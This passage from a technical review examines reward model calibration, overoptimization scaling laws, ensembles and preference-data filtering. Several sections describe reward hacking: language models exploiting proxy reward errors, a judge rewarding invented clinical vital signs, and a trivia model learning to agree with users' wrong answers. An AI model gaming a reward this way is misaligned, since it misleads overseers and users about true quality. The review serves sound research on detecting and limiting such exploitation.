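The model with the lowest ECE was trained on the same three tiers used in the test. It was slightly worse than the ordinary ordinal model at choosing between two responses, the skill needed to filter preference pairs. The researchers exclude RewardBench from one of their overall averages because of known contamination, which means some test examples may have leaked into training data. All three ECE values could be higher on new data.

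Some reward models are well calibrated without any correction. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on human comparisons of summaries. The models' confidence was generally close to their accuracy, and calibration improved with larger models and more training data. LeVine and colleagues tested another reward model on comparisons from the same collection and measured an ECE of 14.5%. That model was right 72.3% of the time, compared with about 65% for Gleave and Irving's largest model. The test subsets may differ, but the results suggest that calibration depends on a model's training and that a more accurate model can be much worse calibrated.

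A reward model can also become better calibrated by becoming less informative. When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels, the model's ECE fell by half on RewardBench, a different dataset from the one it was trained on. They also found that some datasets produce more confident reward models than others, even with the same number of training examples. The same threshold can therefore keep very different shares of a pool, depending on the reward model's training data.

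### Translated and corrupted summaries

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues at Scale AI ran an early test of reward model calibration under distribution shift. They used a small open reward model trained on English summaries of online posts. To shift the distribution, they machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results across the three languages.

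| Post (prompt) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but barely affected confidence. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell from about 86.8% on the English summaries to about 85.7% on the translated ones. A developer who monitored only confidence would hardly have noticed the change.

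To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries at random. With slight corruption, accuracy fell faster than confidence and calibration got worse, but as corruption increased, confidence fell closer to accuracy until calibration was better than on the original English summaries. The results for translated summaries resembled those for a corruption rate of about 15%.

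A likely explanation is that a lightly corrupted summary still has most of the features that produce wide margins, such as fluent phrases and relevant words, while the details that make one summary better have changed or disappeared. Once nearly every word is random, the two summaries' scores converge and the model's confidence approaches 0.5. Its accuracy also approaches 50%, so the model is well calibrated but can't identify the better summary. This calibration wouldn't help a developer much, since a simpler check could reject gibberish.

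Changing the posts had much less effect than changing the summaries. Even with completely random posts, accuracy and confidence fell less than the researchers expected. The model seems to have judged the summaries largely on their own qualities. If other reward models behave the same way, a fluent answer to the wrong question could get a high confidence score.

The researchers also tried to detect the shift from the scores themselves. Their measure, −log(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), is high when both responses have low scores. It was higher for a random pair with translated summaries than for a random English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a cutoff that classified 95% of one kind of pair correctly, it misclassified 71% of the other. The method relies on the overall level of the scores, which Bradley-Terry training does not constrain, so there is little reason to expect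 it to work equally well for every reward model.

This study shows that confidence can stay high as accuracy falls, but it is weak evidence about how often that happens. It covers one small model and one task. LeVine and colleagues say that random word changes don't represent any real shift, and that heavy corruption may make the original labels wrong. Translation errors could also change which summary is better, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

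Gleave and Irving's results also show that calibration need not worsen when the source of the text changes. They trained their models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. The largest model agreed with the human labels on 64.8% of the Reddit pairs and 65.9% of the news pairs, and they describe its probabilities as well calibrated on both. The task and the language stayed the same, which may explain the similar results.

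### Ensembles gave only a weak warning

A single margin doesn't show whether a model lacks relevant data, so Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble of reward models could. They started each member from the same pretrained language model, but gave it a different randomly initialized final layer and trained it on a different random half of the data. They used the variance between the members' probabilities for a pair to estimate how much knowledge was missing.

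To test how well the ensemble's variance predicted its error, the researchers needed the true probability for every pair. They trained one reward model on all the human data, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew artificial labels from them to train the ensemble. They then compared each pair's variance with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation (1 for perfect agreement in order, 0 for none) was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the higher figure accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's combined probabilities were still well calibrated on human labels, so good calibration did not mean that the variance reliably showed where the ensemble lacked data.

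The weak estimate also did not help with active learning, in which a model selects the examples people label next. At each step, the researchers drew 16 unlabeled pairs at random and picked one, until they had picked 4,096 pairs. They tried picking the pair with the lowest confidence, picking the pair the ensemble members disagreed on most, and using a method based on one randomly selected member. None of these was significantly better than picking at random.

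Gleave and Irving suspect that the low-confidence pairs were often ones on which people's votes were close to random, so another label added little. They attribute the ensemble's failure to its members starting from the same pretrained model and so making similar mistakes. In earlier research, a similar method had helped in about three-quarters of a set of simulated robotics and Atari tasks. The negative result may also depend on the small models and on the summarization task, where random choices could already be a strong baseline. The correlation was still rising with the number of members, and Gleave and Irving thought that thousands of members might be enough.

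*RewardUQ* proposes testing this kind of uncertainty separately from ordinary calibration. A method that measures uncertainty can give a range for the probability, such as 0.55 to 0.85, instead of one value. The test penalizes ranges that lie entirely above or below the observed frequency. A range from 0 to 1 would always avoid the penalty but would be useless, so a developer must also check that the ranges are narrow enough to distinguish familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones.

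### Process reward models on harder problems

More recent evidence comes from process reward models, which score a solution after each step instead of comparing finished responses. Developers often interpret the score as the probability that a language model continuing from that step will reach the right answer. An evaluator can check this probability by having the language model finish the solution many times and counting how often it succeeds.

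*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model. It used solutions from six language models on two sets of mathematics problems. MATH500 resembles the reward model's training data, while the AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025 are harder and less familiar. The success rates in the table are for a single complete attempt.

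| Language model writing the solutions | MATH500 success | MATH500 ECE | AIME success | AIME ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 3% | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 9% | 0.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 9% | 0.35 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 8% | 0.48 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 14% | 0.51 |

The ECE was higher on the AIME problems for five of the six models, and the errors were mainly overestimates. This matches what LeVine and colleagues found with translated and lightly corrupted summaries, where accuracy fell but confidence did not fall with it. The AIME result is more relevant to current practice because developers routinely use reward models on problems harder than those the models were trained on.

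Part of the error arises because the reward model's input doesn't include which language model will continue the solution. The same half-finished solution may have a 70% chance of success if a strong language model continues it and 20% if a weak one does, so no single value can be right for both. This helps explain why the ECE on MATH500 was almost three times as high for the weakest language model as for the best-calibrated case.

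Even so, the scores ranked solutions well. When the reward model picked the best of 64 attempts on MATH500, the success rate of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 23% to 48%, and that of R1-Llama-8B from 67% to 82%. On AIME, selection improved five of the six language models, taking R1-Qwen-7B from 14% to 27%. The AIME gains are uncertain because two years of the competition provide only 60 problems, but they suggest that a score can remain useful for choosing between solutions even when it is badly calibrated.

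The wrong values caused a clear failure when Park and colleagues used them to decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 99% chance of at least one success takes

n = log(0.01) / log(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. That is 7 attempts at p = 0.5 and 31 at p = 0.14. With the original scores, the rule made an average of just over one attempt per problem on both datasets, so accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. With corrected scores, it made 15 to 41 attempts on MATH500, depending on the language model, and came within about two points of the accuracy from 64.

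Temperature scaling and two more flexible methods of adjusting the scores typically failed to correct calibration on the AIME problems. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's final layer on 500 questions from the MATH training set, so that the correction could depend on the problem and the step. This lowered the ECE on the AIME problems to between 0.004 and 0.098, although the retraining included no AIME problems.

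Those low figures are partly due to how rarely the language models succeeded. When nearly every solution fails, a model that always predicts almost zero has a very low ECE. Park and colleagues also averaged the error with equal weight on every bin, regardless of how many predictions it contained. By that measure, the corrected scores were still off by 0.13 to 0.40 on the AIME problems. Bins with few predictions matter a great deal to a developer who keeps only high-scoring data, because high scores are rare on hard problems.

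### New styles, stronger models and other users

RM-Bench tests how reward models handle a change of style. The presentation favors the correct response at the easy level and the wrong one at the hard level. *WildReward* gives the accuracy of ten reward models at each level, including the four below.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
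| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| WildReward-8B | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

These accuracy figures also limit how well calibrated a model can be. Confidence in the favored response is never below 50%, and the ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The Skywork model was right on 42.1% of the hard pairs, so its ECE there must be at least 7.9 points, even after temperature scaling. If its average confidence on these pairs was 75%, the ECE was at least 32.9 points.

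The same Skywork model was right on 94.3% of RewardBench, so its high score on a familiar benchmark did little to predict its drop in accuracy at the hard level of RM-Bench. WildReward-8B scored lower on RewardBench, at 86.0%, but lost far less accuracy at that hard level. Its developers think this is because real users complain about long answers that are wrong.

The kind of change seems to matter as much as its size. Random words remove the features that a reward model relies on, and its confidence eventually falls. Attractive formatting or extra length can strengthen those features without making the answer better, so confidence may stay high or even rise. LeVine and colleagues found that calibration recovers under extreme corruption, but this doesn't show that it would recover on responses that are unfamiliar because they are unusually polished.

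Judges tend to be less confident when both answers come from strong language models. In Kargi and Salinas's data, the typical score gap was 0.61 points when both answers came from models in the top quarter of the ratings, and 1.54 points when one came from the top quarter and the other from the bottom. After rescaling, these gaps correspond to confidences of about 55% to 59% and 64% to 72%, depending on the judge. The lower confidence between strong models may be appropriate, since their answers are closer in quality. But a developer who keeps the same threshold as language models improve will discard a growing share of comparisons between good answers.

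Rescaling may also fail when the voters change. Kargi and Salinas tested their judges on a second LMArena collection and on ComparIA, a French government website that collects votes on French-language prompts, and reported failures for Qwen judges. They advise developers to recheck how agreement changes with the score gap before trusting the method on new data. Their low ECE of 0.03 therefore applies to one judge and one population of voters.

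### Checking confidence on a new source

A developer can sometimes correct for a shift without new labels by giving more weight to the old labeled pairs that resemble the new data. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* sets out two conditions for this. People must label the same pair the same way in both settings, and the old data must include every kind of pair that appears in the new data. The first condition may fail if a company moves its reward model from programmers to teenagers, who could prefer different answers to the same question. The second fails if all the old pairs are in English and all the new ones are in French.

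Otherwise, the developer needs labels from the new source. If accuracy is around 80%, labeling 200 random pairs gives an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. But only 20 of those pairs will be in the most confident tenth, and the margin of error for that group is about 18 points. A developer who plans to keep only the most confident pairs should sample directly from that group. Labeling 200 of its pairs would reduce the margin of error to about 5.5 points and cost about $100 at 50 cents a label.

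## Does confidence survive optimization?

The tests in the previous section used responses produced before any optimization against the reward model. Optimization favors whatever the model scores highly, including responses it overrates, so good calibration on those tests may not hold afterward. In experiments that measured quality against a fixed standard, reward scores kept rising after quality had begun to fall. Ensembles and uncertainty estimates help when reward models make different mistakes, but they do little to reveal mistakes the models share.

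### How training leaves the calibration data behind

Researchers usually measure how far a language model has moved from the original by its KL divergence. They draw responses from the new model, divide each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the original, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Identical models have a divergence of 0. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

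Optimization changes how much each of the reward model's errors matters. Suppose all responses get the same score except for 1%, which have a feature that raises their score by 3. The model's confidence is 30 percentage points too high on comparisons involving that 1% and exactly right elsewhere. In a random sample, the average error is only 0.3 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty of strength β multiplies a response's probability by e^(score/β), so with β = 0.5 the overrated responses become about 400 times as likely relative to the rest. Their share rises from 1% to 80%, and the average error rises to 24 percentage points, although the reward model hasn't changed.

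### The gold-reward experiment

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a reward model in place of people, because collecting human judgments at every step of optimization would be very expensive. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

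Both scores rose at first. The gold score then fell while the proxy score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the original model's average gold score is 0, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimization lowers the score. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to 0 at four times the KL divergence of its peak, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to 0 at about 7.4 times that of its own peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

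The table uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.25, and assumes a proxy score of 1.2d. The real proxy scores were roughly proportional to d, but a straight line didn't predict them well. The last two columns apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the selected response's average lead over an average response from the original model.

| n | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Confidence from proxy | Confidence from gold |
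|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.28 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The proxy's overconfidence grows from 11 points to 32, and temperature scaling on ordinary pairs doesn't prevent this. Gao and colleagues rescaled every proxy's scores to fit the gold model's probabilities on held-out pairs, and the proxy and gold scores still diverged. Any adjustment that preserves the order of the proxy's scores would still put its top-scoring response out of 60,000 above its top-scoring response out of 1,000, even though the one from 60,000 has a lower gold score.

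Larger proxies had smaller values of b and so withstood more optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from that model, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

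The experiment measures loss of agreement with the gold reward model, not with people, so it can't detect cases where the gold model rewards something people don't want. Gao and colleagues also note that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, so the curves may not hold for much more capable models.

### Newer versions of the experiment

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the overoptimization curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the human-written one in the dataset. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove overoptimization and may have made it worse. A developer who filters pairs for DPO therefore still needs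 to check for it.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the best-of-n experiment in 2026 with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used it to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern also held when they added random noise that changed a third of the labels.

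Their theory explains why. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average gain from optimization is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise this limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better responses. A developer can therefore allow more optimization as the dataset grows, but only slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by 40%.

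The same formula suggests that a filter does little harm just by shrinking the dataset, since discarding half of 300,000 comparisons lowers √(log M) by less than 3%. But the researchers varied M by adding or removing whole prompts in a random order. A confidence filter removes particular kinds of comparison, and it could do much more harm if those comparisons would have corrected the proxy's mistakes.

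### Why an ensemble can agree on a mistake

A developer who trains several reward models can combine their scores to discourage overoptimization. The simplest method is to average them. More cautious methods are to take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. Afrin and Shihab's review cites two 2023 papers on these ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste and colleagues, found that ensembles reduce the problem. *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues, found that some reward hacking remains. In that paper, ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only because of that training, but every member still missed some of the same flaws.

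Averaging removes only the errors that differ between members. If J reward models each have an error variance of σ² and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

If four reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the error variance of their average score is 0.625σ². If the correlation comes from a common error, that error makes up half of each model's error variance but 80% of the average's. Best-of-n on the average score therefore selects mainly for the shared error. Adding more models with the same correlation never reduces the average's error variance below 0.5σ².

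Penalizing disagreement among reward models can favor a mistake they share. Suppose three models give a flawed response scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and give a better but unusual response scores of 1, 2 and 3. The flawed response averages 3 and the better one averages 2, a lead of 1 point. Subtracting each response's standard deviation from its average lowers the scores to 2.9 and 1, which widens the lead to 1.9. The models are confident about the flawed response because they all learned to overrate the same feature.

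Afrin and Shihab measured this correlation in real models. A panel of four judges reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would. The formula implies an average correlation of about 0.56, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

They also tested ensembles on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and measured true quality with a program that checks final answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and up to five judges chose the best. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement gave 10.8%, too close to the plain average to show an advantage. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on about 37% of the problems, so every method failed to pick a correct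 answer on most of the problems that had one.

Ensembles reduced overestimation more clearly than they improved selection. The best single judge overestimated the quality of its chosen answers by significantly more than the average of all five did. The evidence is limited because the language model solved only 3% of problems on a single attempt, and the judges may do better on stronger models' answers. But it fits Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles help but don't solve the problem.

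### Uncertainty as part of the reward

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using uncertainty to change how much a language model learns from each score in group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement learning method compares several responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score from each response's score and dividing by the standard deviation. In one of the paper's examples, a padded, repetitive response gets 20 points and a concise, useful one gets 8. The group's average is 9, so training discourages the useful response and strongly encourages the padded one.

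Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the method treats a wide range as a sign of noise. It multiplies the response's effect on training by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

If the signal variance is 4, a response with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its effect, while one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

Pan and colleagues tested the predictions on three existing datasets, using the datasets' own ratings as the standard of true quality. In one of them, UltraFeedback, the ratings came from AI. On the half of the responses with the narrowest ranges, their model explained 54%, 79% and 99% of the variation in ratings on the three datasets, compared with 53%, 77% and 96% for the best competing methods. These are modest improvements in finding reliable scores on familiar data. They claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward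 hacking, but they don't train a language model in the reported experiments, and they leave broader tests during reinforcement learning to future work.

The method's statistical guarantee, that its ranges contain the true rating at least 90% of the time, also depends on new responses coming from the same distribution as the responses used to calibrate the ranges. Optimization breaks this condition because it is meant to change the responses a model produces. The ranges might still widen on unfamiliar responses, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that they will.

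Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a penalty during training, though with simple game-playing agents and simulated robots instead of language models. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with disagreement among five value estimates and among three simulated annotators. In a 10-by-10 grid, some squares were traps that gave a reward but that the designer had defined as undesirable. Over the last 100 episodes, the agent trained with the penalty visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent, a reduction of 93.6%.

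The average reward per episode also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Singha describes this as intended, because the agent was giving up the traps' rewards. But reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so the agent may often have failed to reach it, unless other penalties lowered its total. A fair assessment should report how often the agent completed the task as well as how often it avoided the traps.

The method assumes that the reward is most misleading where uncertainty is highest. This assumption fails when all the estimates share a mistake, because they agree and the measured uncertainty is low. The penalty also applies wherever annotators disagree, so it discourages actions that are merely controversial as well as actions that exploit an error.

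### Cautious training before optimization

Developers often try to limit overoptimization by starting from a model that stays close to well-tested behavior. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) that this can backfire. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter language model, each held closer to the original model than the one before. They then optimized each version against an ensemble of three reward models and judged true quality by exact answers to GSM8K problems. Their measure of accumulated damage was 31 for the version held least closely to the original, 43 for the middle one and 146 for the one held most closely.

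The evidence for a general effect is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested only three settings and report no repeat runs. Three random values would fall in increasing order one time in six. They also applied a stronger penalty to the more cautious versions during the second stage, so the first stage may not have caused the difference.

The damage measure is a problem. It subtracts the relative change in accuracy from the relative change in the reward score, and counts only the periods when this gap is positive. The gap was mostly negative, and for the least cautious version it once reached about −3 million. A value that extreme would result if the first batch had no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by about one ten-millionth.

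The study's explanation is that cautious training makes responses less varied, which leads them into areas where the reward models are unreliable. But variety was almost the same for all three versions, and the most cautious version's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. Disagreement within the ensemble did rise slightly with caution, from 1.80 to 2.09. The study gives developers a reason to test whether caution helps before relying on it, but it doesn't establish that caution makes reward hacking worse.

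### Calibrating on the responses that training will favor

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate how much it helps to collect new labels and retrain the reward model between rounds. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and retrains before each one, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round but didn't test this.

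Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, look for a cheaper method that corrects the judge once, before optimization begins. They show that the loss from optimizing against the corrected judge is at most

(λ / 2) × C × V,

where λ is the strength of optimization and V is the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labeled sample. C is the largest ratio between a response's probability after training and its probability in that sample, over a range of possible rewards. If a response makes up 0.1% of the labeled sample but could become 40% of the trained model's output, C is at least 400. A small average error on the labeled sample then offers little protection.

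Their method, envelope sampling, chooses a sample that minimizes the worst possible C. It starts with a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge, then gives extra weight to that model's rarer responses. People label this sample, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge before training the final model. The theory assumes that the judge's scores are already fairly close to true quality, which developers usually can't verify.

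In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. The judge rewarded agreement with the user, while true quality was measured against the known answers. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers still left an error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct. With 256 labels from envelope sampling instead, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

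The second experiment was closer to practical use. A language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an AI judge scored their completeness. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the model had invented them. The researchers corrected the judge's instructions using eight labeled notes, then trained the language model with DPO. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the labels and rated the final notes on a scale from 0 to 1.

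| Source of the eight labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

If 1.6% of notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a random sample of eight has only a 12% chance of including such a note. The judge's completeness score rose after both kinds of correction, so a developer watching only that score would not have noticed the difference.

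This is the best evidence among these studies that careful calibration can survive optimization, but it covers only two tasks. In the trivia experiment, the researchers calculated the ideal result of training instead of training a model. No physicians rated the clinical notes. A related model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the judge's instructions, so the correction and the final rating could miss the same errors.

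### Adversarial tests

Before optimization, a developer can look for exploitable errors in a reward model by testing it on deliberately flawed responses. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs for this purpose. Each pairs a good response with a flawed one that fits one of 13 patterns, such as unsupported claims of authority, missing steps in the reasoning, or polished answers to a different question. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the good responses, a language model wrote flawed versions of about the same length, and law students reviewed the pairs under the attorneys' supervision.

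Eight open reward models scored the good response higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but their accuracy was much lower on some patterns. When the flawed response left out appropriate caveats, accuracy ranged from 21% to 77%. FsfairX, the reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used to build UltraMix, was right on only 40% of these pairs. A filter that discarded labels contradicted by its scores would have removed the correct label for most of them.

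The team compared two ways of repairing a reward model. The first was to train it further on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial pairs. The second, HARVE, doesn't require training. It takes pairs that fooled the model and finds the average difference between the model's final internal states for the flawed and good responses. It then changes the weights of the scoring layer so that this difference has less influence on the score.

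For each reward model, the team chose three or four of its worst patterns to repair. Average accuracy on these was 62% before repair, 70% after the better version of further training and 86% after HARVE. Accuracy on the other patterns rose only from 80% to 81%, so a repair seems to fix the patterns it targets without helping much with others. The benchmark also uses fixed pairs, so it doesn't show whether a repaired model withstands optimization, which may expose flaws that nobody has thought to test for.

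### Selected responses as training data

When developers use a reward model to choose training examples, they apply the same kind of optimization pressure as best-of-n sampling. Keeping a fraction f of a dataset shifts it by a KL divergence of log(1/f), so developers can compare the strength of different filters.

| Share of data kept | KL divergence | Best-of-n with about the same divergence |
|---|---|---|
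| 65% | 0.43 | n = 3 |
| 10% | 2.3 | n = 26 |
| 1% | 4.6 | n = 271 |

Skywork's filter kept 65% of its pool, so it applied very little optimization pressure by this measure. That may be one reason its reward model could safely check so many labels. Keeping only the highest-scoring 1% of responses is much riskier, even if the reward model is just as accurate on average. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, so the comparison between filtering and best-of-n is only approximate. It should be more reliable than a comparison with reinforcement learning, since filtering and best-of-n both choose among existing responses.

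Optimization pressure also builds up over repeated rounds of selection. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to pick the best of 10 responses to each prompt, trains a new model that reproduces these choices perfectly, and then uses the same reward model to pick the best of 10 responses from the new model. This is equivalent to picking the best of 100 from the original model, and a third round makes it the best of 1,000. Even though each round picks only the best of 10, selection by the third round could be well past the point where true quality peaks.

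## Does discarding low-confidence pairs improve models?

Some experiments found that language models improve when developers train on the easiest preference pairs and drop the rest, while others found that the hard pairs were the ones worth keeping. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure difficulty differently. Let p again be the probability that the scoring model gives to the labeled winner. Some studies discard near ties, where p is close to 0.5, while others mainly discard pairs where the model scores the labeled loser well above the winner, so that p is far below 0.5.

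### Experiments that favor easy pairs

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, tested whether a very small reward model could choose training data for a larger language model. They trained the reward model on 30% of the human labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. The reward model then labeled the remaining 50,000 or so pairs, marking the response it scored higher as preferred. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps between the two scores and used them to train the larger model with DPO. The table shows how often a Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored the larger model's response after DPO above its response before DPO.

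| Training pairs | 125M reward model, 1.3B language model | 0.5B reward model, 7B language model |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |
| Most confident 50% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Most confident 75% | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| All, with the reward model's labels | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| All, with human labels | 64.4% | 61.8% |

The reward model supplied the labels, so they always matched its scores. The filter removed only pairs with small margins, so this is fairly direct evidence that near ties can be worth discarding.

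The comparison with human labels is much less reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two language models score 71.5% and 71.1% with human labels on the same dataset, 7 to 9 points higher than in this test. Those gaps are about as large as the filter's biggest effect, and each result comes from a single run.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, remove the pairs that are hardest for the language model itself. (This is a different team from the one behind the gold-reward experiment.) Their method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a DPO model on each half and has each model score the other half. Three such splits give each pair scores from three models that did not train on it. A pair's difficulty is the average of −log p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the labelled preference. Since −log p is 0.69 at p = 0.5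 and 3.0 at p = 0.05, discarding the hardest pairs removes those whose labels the models contradict before it removes near ties.

The researchers kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. Mistral 7B trained on these pairs had a 28.9% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, compared with 12.5% for ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B had a 25.3% win rate, compared with 15.5%. The ordinary DPO figures come from another paper, so differences in training settings may explain part of these gaps. In the researchers' own runs, which used the same settings for every selection of pairs, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

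Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on a dataset of 7,000 pairs. The best share of pairs to keep rose with model size, from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion. A developer who tunes a threshold on a small model may therefore discard pairs that a larger model could learn from.

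The researchers also argue that wrong labels are not the main problem, because flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not prevent the decline. But flipping every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% are wrong, flipping every label leaves 70% wrong. The researchers themselves judge two of their three hardest examples to be mislabeled. In one, the user asks for punctuation, and the response labeled as better adds a long description of the Pacific coast, while the other just punctuates the text.

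### Experiments that favor hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only the hardest 10% of pairs. They score both responses in each pair with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, subtract the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, and keep the pairs with the smallest result. They reason that pairs the model already gets right teach it little.

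They describe the selected pairs as boundary cases, but the calculation keeps the sign of the gap, so a pair at p = 0.05 counts as harder than a near tie. If the Llama model scores the rejected response higher in 20% to 30% of pairs, as FsfairX did in four public datasets, the hardest tenth contains no near ties, only pairs that Selective DPO would discard first.

To test the selection, Qi, Xu and Jin trained reward models with 2 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained language models with 8 billion parameters using DPO and measured their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length because judges tend to favor longer answers.

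| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All | Language model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

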